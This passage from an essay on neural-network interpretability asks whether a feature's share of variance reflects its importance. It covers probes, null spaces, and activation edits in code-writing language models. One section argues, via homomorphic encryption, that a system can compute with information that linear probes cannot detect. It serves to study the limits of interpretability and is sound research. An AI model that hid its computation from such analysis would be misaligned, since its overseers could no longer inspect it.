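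An intervention in the 2024 study fits this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues took each feature's difference vector from the regression and added multiples of it to the representation of every test input. Moving along the easy feature's vector flipped every answer about the easy feature and none about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's vector did the reverse, except when the change was extremely large, and much smaller changes were enough to flip the answers. The regression had therefore found directions that the network uses for both features, and only the ranking of the features by variance was wrong.

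### Why the easy feature takes up more of the layer

Learning order explains part of the gap, since the gap narrows when the network learns the hard feature first. Even before training, a linear probe can decode the easy feature from the last layer with at least 98% accuracy, and the network learns to output it almost immediately. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is getting better at the hard feature.

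The label "odd or even" is another part of the reason, because it may capture very little of the activity that the network uses to compute the answer. Here is an invented layer with four units that depend only on how many of the four inputs are 1:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
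| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 + 2 × unit 3 − 2 × unit 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a weighted sum that gives the right answer every time. But odd and even patterns have nearly the same average activations, so if all 16 patterns of the four inputs are equally common, the label "odd or even" explains 1% of the layer's variance.

Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by giving each of the 16 patterns its own one-hot label, which makes a saturated model of the four inputs. In the invented layer, this model explains 100% of the variance. In networks trained on both features at once, a large gap remained even with these labels. In networks trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature.

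This correction requires knowing exactly which inputs a feature depends on. For a language model, researchers have no such list.

Other properties of the data affected the shares. Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature with frequency $p$ and difference vector $d$ contributes $p(1-p)\lVert d \rVert^2$ to the variance. With the same $d$, the rare feature contributes 36% as much as the common one. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence, or that had more possible values, tended to explain more variance in layers near the output.

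The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. Some image networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When these networks had to report the color, texture and shape of a single object, they represented shape most strongly, although they learned it most slowly. Some small networks also slightly favored the hard feature when trained with both the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units. A researcher therefore can't correct a measured share by assuming that every hard feature is ten times as important as its variance suggests.

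### What a small share can hide

Simplifying a layer by keeping only its largest principal components may discard features that the network needs. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the top two components of one network, it still output the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four components.

Low-variance directions also matter in language models. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the directions with the most variance in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between:

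| Directions kept | Share of variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance times the model's sensitivity to changes along it. Variance is concentrated in a few directions, and small random changes had about the same effect in every direction, so the formula implies that importance is concentrated too. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly. Outliers are a more likely explanation for the damage. If a few extreme tokens produce most of the variance, the discarded 5% can contain most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from each other. The formula may be wrong, but the table shows that a model can depend heavily on the last few percent of its variance.

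Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks that needed only the easy one. Suppose that in a network trained on both, the easy feature accounts for ten times as much variance as the hard one, their effects are orthogonal, and nothing else varies. For a large balanced set of inputs, this network's squared distances correlate at 0.995 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with those of a network that represents only the hard one. Its RDM barely reflects the hard feature, even though the network computes that feature just as well.

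Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look especially similar to each other either. In later experiments in *Representation biases*, some networks trained on several hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. Two networks can compute the same nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps, so their representational distances needn't match.

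A feature's share of variance was a poor measure of how much the original network used it, but it helped predict which feature a later learner would rely on. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Computing on encrypted data

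In the networks discussed so far, a linear readout could recover both features. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to argue that a system can compute with information that a linear readout can't recover. Homomorphic encryption is a way to compute on data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the value the ordinary computation would have had at that step.

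A simple scheme for exclusive-or shows how this can work. To hide a bit $b$, flip a fair coin to get a key $k$ and store $c = b \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. For two hidden bits,

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (b_1 \oplus b_2) \oplus (k_1 \oplus k_2)$$

so combining the encrypted bits gives an encrypted version of the correct answer, with $k_1 \oplus k_2$ as its key. The original bits never appear along the way.

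Now suppose a layer stores $c$ in one unit and $k$ in another. Each unit has a 50% chance of being 1, whatever the value of $b$. The average representation is therefore the same for $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, so $b$ accounts for 0% of the variance, even though a later layer can recover $b$ exactly. A researcher who knew $k$ could find the missing variance in the interaction between $b$ and $k$, but it would look like noise to one who didn't.

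Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can perform any computation built from additions and multiplications on encrypted data. A system can therefore use a feature even when the feature explains little of the variance or a linear probe fails to decode it. This doesn't show that trained networks encrypt anything, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push networks toward simpler formats. They note that fully homomorphic schemes are too slow for many practical uses.

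They still think representations are worth analyzing. In their view, the features with large shares do play an important causal role in these networks, and a two-task network resembles an easy-task one precisely because part of the computation is the same. But a *complete* account is difficult, since researchers may keep finding the strong, simple signals and overlook the others. They recommend starting from a full description of the system's behavior and checking how much of it the known representations explain. For the two-feature network, this check would quickly reveal that something was missing, because the easy feature can't account for the second output.

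I think this is right about what such analyses miss, but it doesn't guarantee that the features they find are important. The easy feature was important because the researchers trained the network to report it. In other networks, a feature with a large share of the variance may have no role.

### Variance that later layers ignore

The same two-feature networks illustrate the reverse error. The last layer feeds only two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the layer's units. A change in the layer's activity at right angles to both weight vectors leaves both outputs unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two of the layer's dimensions must therefore be irrelevant to behavior, however much they vary.

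Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a general definition. Let $\psi$ be everything the network computes after the layer, and let $X$ be a set of representations. The behavioral null space contains every change $v$ that makes no difference to the output:

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

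A factor whose effect lies entirely in this space can account for any share of the variance without influencing the output. The choice of $X$ matters because a unit that is off for every tested input may switch on for another. A change can also alter an intermediate layer without affecting the final output.

Networks often keep information that their task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers to report just one of shape, texture and color. Probes could still decode the other two with above-chance accuracy, though usually less accurately than from an untrained network. Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorize it.

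Language models can have a great deal of variance that hardly reaches the output layer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component of Pythia-160M accounts for these shares:

| Activations | Trained model | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 4.1–4.4% |
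| Layer 11, the last | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The model computes its next-token scores from the normalized activations in the last row, where no direction holds more than 6% of the variance. Most of the variance along the dominant direction in layer 11 therefore has little direct influence on those scores. Earlier layers may still use that direction, for example to control attention. But a factor that lined up with it could have a share of over 90% in layer 4 and much less influence on the prediction than we would expect from that share.

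### Rewriting a program with factor effects

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, used factor effects to edit the internal state of models that write computer code. Their factors are the function that a program computes (such as the sum of a number's digits), the programming language, and the strategy, which is either a loop or recursion. They propose that the model's internal state is approximately additive:

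$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(\text{function}) + Z_L(\text{language}) + Z_S(\text{strategy})$$

The state $Z$ consists of the keys and values that a transformer stores for each token, which later tokens read through attention. Every prompt in the experiment describes a task and ends with the same formatting instruction. Once the model has processed the prompt, Christensen and colleagues block attention to the parts of the description that name the task. The model then has to write the program from what it stored at the formatting instruction.

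To turn a digit sum into a digit product in Java, they average the difference between the states for the two functions over the other languages and add it to the Java state:

$$\Delta_F = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{other languages}} \left[\bar Z(\text{product}, \text{language}) - \bar Z(\text{sum}, \text{language})\right]$$

If the additive model is correct, the language effects cancel and only the difference between two main effects remains. No Java prompt contributes to the edit, so success means that the difference carries over to a language that wasn't used to estimate it. They tested this in three ways:

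| Test | What the original prompt specifies | What the edit adds | What the program must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | A function and a language | The change from the old function to a new one | Compute the new function in the same language |
| Installation | A language only | A function | Compute that function in the given language |
| Composition | Neither | A function and a language, estimated separately | Compute that function in that language |

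They applied the same tests to edits of language and strategy. A program counted as a success only if it passed six tests of its output and was written in the intended language or used the intended strategy.

Christensen and colleagues first compared 26 models on 310 coding tasks and picked the three that performed best with the blocked description: two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7, which compresses all its input into a fixed-size state. In these models, edits estimated from other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the same context. Composing function and language also worked well, but adding strategy as a third factor made success substantially less common. Each condition had only 36 trials, or 72 when it included strategy, so small differences between conditions mean little.

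The same edits had no such effect in the control model, Pythia-6.9B, which had little training on code, so the method doesn't work in every language model. This result reveals little about how Pythia represents programs, because a model that can't write the program will fail with or without the edits. Random edits and edits toward a wrong value are better controls for the capable models, and they didn't have the same effect either.

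### Shares and edits compared

Christensen and colleagues also decomposed the variance at each layer for 20 functions written in every language. In the capable models, function accounted for more variance than language in the middle layers, and language accounted for more in the earlier and later layers. In Pythia, language accounted for more variance at every layer.

Function explains a large share of the variance in the middle layers, which is consistent with the success of the function edits. Language explains a smaller share in those layers, but the language edits also worked, although their effect may have come through other layers. We could not have predicted from the order of the shares which factors an edit could control.

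The edits also showed that the effects were not fully additive. When Christensen and colleagues took the loop strategy effect from Haskell prompts and added it to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style instead of the ordinary loop it wrote when asked for a loop in words. The strategy effect therefore included something specific to Haskell, which in analysis of variance is an interaction between strategy and language.

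Averages can also lose essential details. In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues gave the model a program for an invented function that adds up a number's digits and then adds the number of digits. They transferred the resulting state to a prompt without an example. In Gemma-4-31B, states from single programs produced the invented function in 42 of 50 cases, but the average of those states produced an ordinary digit sum, without the added digit count, in all ten languages.

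A stricter test used changes to a function, such as doubling its result or squaring each digit first. The edit for each target was derived only from other functions, languages and wordings. It produced the correct program in 111 of 160 cases in RWKV-7, 88 in Qwen3.6-27B, 71 in Gemma-4-26B and 48 in Gemma-4-31B. Random and wrong edits never produced it. Of RWKV-7's 49 incorrect programs, 48 visibly contained the intended change but carried it out wrongly.

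### Equal loss, different results

Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences to study how reusable effects arise. Each sequence combines one of three "functions" with one of eight "languages." The function determines the statistics of a string of symbols, and the language determines which tokens stand for those symbols. For example, one function makes every third symbol the sum of the previous two, modulo 3, with occasional errors. The languages share most of their tokens, but each has some of its own.

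One kind of model could attend only to the current position and the seven before it. The other could attend to the whole sequence. Both learned to predict the next token almost perfectly. The researchers then gave each model a 36-token description followed by four blank tokens, blocked attention to the description, and added function and language effects at the blanks:

| | Eight-position window | Full attention |
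|---|---|---|
| Loss above the best possible | 0.00076 nats | 0.00084 nats |
| Success at composition | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Estimated belief in the intended function after the edit | 0.95 | 0.33 |

An uninformed model would assign a probability of one third, so the edit had no visible effect on the full-attention model's probability for the function. Even with the correct description and no edit, that model succeeded only 8% of the time once attention to the description was blocked. It hadn't stored the function at the blanks, presumably because it could always attend to the description, whereas the model with the short window had to pass the information along.

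The 0.09 therefore shows only that the full-attention model had no reusable representation of the function to edit at the blanks. The model could still have one elsewhere. The first model had eight layers and the second had four, so the window may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, two models with nearly the same loss can keep the same information in different places. The same problem affected a large model, Mistral-Small-3.2, where edits at the end of the prompt largely failed.

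### What an edit leaves open

A successful edit is stronger evidence than a share of variance because it tests whether changing the representation changes the output. But the network might never produce the edited representation by itself.

The layer for *walk* and *run* shows how this happens. The average difference between verbs and nouns is (0, 3). Adding it to *walk* as a noun, (4, 0), gives (4, 3). Because of the interaction, this differs from the real representation of *walk* as a verb, (4, 2). Suppose the next layer has a unit that activates only when unit 2 is above 2.5. Among the real cell means, only *run* as a verb activates it, but the edited *walk* does too. If that unit raises the network's score for "verb," the edit will appear to work, but through a connection that *walk* as a verb doesn't normally use.

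Grant and colleagues showed that edited representations often lie outside the normal range. They tested three common editing methods, including edits with a mean difference, and in each case the edited representations differed more from the natural ones than the natural ones differed among themselves. Even swapping a single coordinate can cause this. For example, the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on the edge of a circular cloud of radius $r$ centered at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the cloud, about $1.4r$ from its center.

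Such a departure is harmless if it stays in the behavioral null space, but it is a problem if it activates a normally inactive pathway or changes behavior that the experiment doesn't check. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit succeeded through a dormant pathway, and a reply in which Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps edited representations closer to natural ones. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, the penalty reduces the departure overall but doesn't specifically target the harmful part.

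The size of an edit is also worth checking. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests whether an added vector still works when rescaled to the length of the change that a matching pair of prompts produces. Christensen and colleagues added their main edits at full natural strength and found that somewhat weaker or stronger edits also worked. By contrast, Yan and colleagues reversed a component in their interventions on task subspaces instead of just removing it.

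A partial edit can move a network's state off a curved code. If a layer places the months around a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the center, where no month lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that follow the curve. Christensen and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved Gemma's state gradually from one function to another. The model switched abruptly, and near the switch it wrote fewer valid programs.

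A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The network may store the information elsewhere, as in the full-attention model, or recompute it from earlier tokens, as may have happened when Zhang and Marin-Llobet moved the language timer.

Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the factor is the only cause of the output. A strong edit can override other features that would normally contribute, which Lampinen and colleagues call causal preemption. Researchers also usually choose what to edit by looking at regressions, clusters or principal components. If those methods miss a low-variance feature, researchers won't think to edit it, and it can remain undiscovered even when their other edits succeed.
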